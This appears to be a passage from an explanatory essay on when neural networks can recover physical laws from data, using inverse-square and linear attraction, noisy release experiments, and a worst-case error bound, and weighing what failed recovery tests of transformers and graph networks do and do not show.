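At distance 1, both laws give an acceleration of 1, which is exactly what an object starting there and moving sideways at speed 1 needs to stay on a circle. The object therefore follows the same circle at the same speed under both laws. No one could tell the laws apart from this motion alone, even with a perfect recording of unlimited length or a larger network.

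A different experiment, releasing the object from rest at distance 2, can distinguish the two laws. Under the inverse-square law, the object's initial acceleration is 1/4 and it is at distance 1.98 after 0.4 time units. Under the linear law, its initial acceleration is 2 and it is at distance 1.84 after the same time.

Yuan and Liu then add measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is almost as large as this gap. With one release, the best possible test picks the wrong law 24.5 percent of the time. With 16 releases, the error falls to 0.3 percent. On the circular orbit, the error stays at 50 percent no matter how many times the measurement is repeated.

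How easily an experiment can distinguish the two laws also depends on the measurement time and the release distance. Waiting until 0.6 time units to measure reduces the number of releases needed for a 1 percent error rate from 12 to three. But if the object is released from a distance of about 1.03 and measured only at 0.6 time units, both laws again predict the same reading.

Yuan and Liu also give a general condition for recovery. Let $\kappa$ be the largest difference between any two candidate laws that give identical readings in every permitted experiment, where "difference" means the root-mean-square gap between their predicted rates of change over a chosen range of states. No method can guarantee an expected squared error below

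$$\frac{\kappa^2}{4},$$

because the safest answer for such a pair lies halfway between the two laws, at a distance of $\kappa/2$ from each. If $\kappa$ is zero, enough experiments can make the worst-case error as small as one likes. Recovery is therefore possible exactly when at least one permitted experiment can separate each pair of different laws.

The result assumes that the true law is among the candidates and that the noise is random, repeatable and of known size. The set of candidates must also be compact, which means roughly that for any chosen precision, a finite list of examples can approximate all of them. "Recovery" means finding the right rates of change within the chosen range, not a unique formula. The result doesn't guarantee recovery from passive video.

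For an unknown law, the first assumption is the hardest to check. Mayo warns that one hypothesis can do much better than another and still be poorly tested, because neither may be right. An attraction of $1/r^{1.9}$ also gives the same circular orbit, and its acceleration at distance 2 is 0.268, compared with 0.25 for the inverse square. The 16 releases that rule out the linear law would hardly help to distinguish it from the inverse square. With the same measurement at 0.4 time units, that would take roughly 100,000 releases for a 1 percent error rate.

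Sensors can also obscure a law. Yuan and Liu describe a system in which a less sensitive sensor exactly cancels a stronger response to a push, so no sequence of pushes reveals the true strength of the response. Measuring a known reference state resolves this ambiguity. The graph network for gravity had a similar ambiguity between the masses and $G$.

Real planetary orbits are more informative than Yuan and Liu's circle. Inverse-square gravity and linear attraction both produce ellipses, but under linear attraction the sun sits at the centre instead of at a focus, and every orbit takes the same time. SciNet's simulated planets, however, moved on circles, which many force laws could have produced.

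If a program returned the inverse-square law from a single circular orbit, the law must have come from the program's existing bias or from leakage, because the data could not have determined it. Its success would not be evidence of how it would perform on a problem where that bias was wrong.

### What a failure refutes

A single counterexample would refute the claim that every network that predicts orbits accurately will apply Newton's law to new tasks, and Vafa and colleagues provided strong evidence of one. No number of successes could prove a general claim like this.

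A failure is weaker evidence about a whole type of network. Liu and colleagues changed the encoding and the context, and could then read the force almost perfectly from a transformer's activations. They didn't repeat the original test, but their result means the original failure can't establish what transformers in general can learn.

When a method fails to recover a known law, the test itself may also be at fault. An oracle control helps check for this by giving the same test to a model that receives the true state. If that model also fails, the problem is probably in the test.

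The Bayesian calculation in the table above assumed that a reliable method passes 95 percent of the time. If the data are instead so uninformative that reliable and unreliable methods both pass only 10 percent of the time, a failure leaves the probability that the method is reliable unchanged at 0.30.

An oracle control can rule out only some of the possible faults in a test. The oracle of Vafa and colleagues had better information than the transformer, so its success supported the scoring but didn't show that the law could be recovered from the transformer's inputs. To show that, a conventional method would have to recover the law from the same inputs.

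Liu and colleagues remark that general-purpose networks are unlikely to be trusted with unknown laws if they can't recover simple known ones. This is reasonable as a rule about trust, because someone who can't check a network's answer independently has little reason to believe it after the network has failed on a fair, easier problem.

The rule applies only if a method is unable to recover known laws, and one failed attempt doesn't show that. A law that physicists find simple may be hard for a network to learn from its data, while an unfamiliar law may be easier if the experiments vary the right quantities.

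A method's failure on known laws does not make its later results worthless. The version of the graph network that Cranmer and colleagues used on dark matter had failed on charged particles, but its formula stayed accurate on simulated halos that they had left out of the fit. The earlier failure was a good reason to require that check, but not to reject the formula once it passed.
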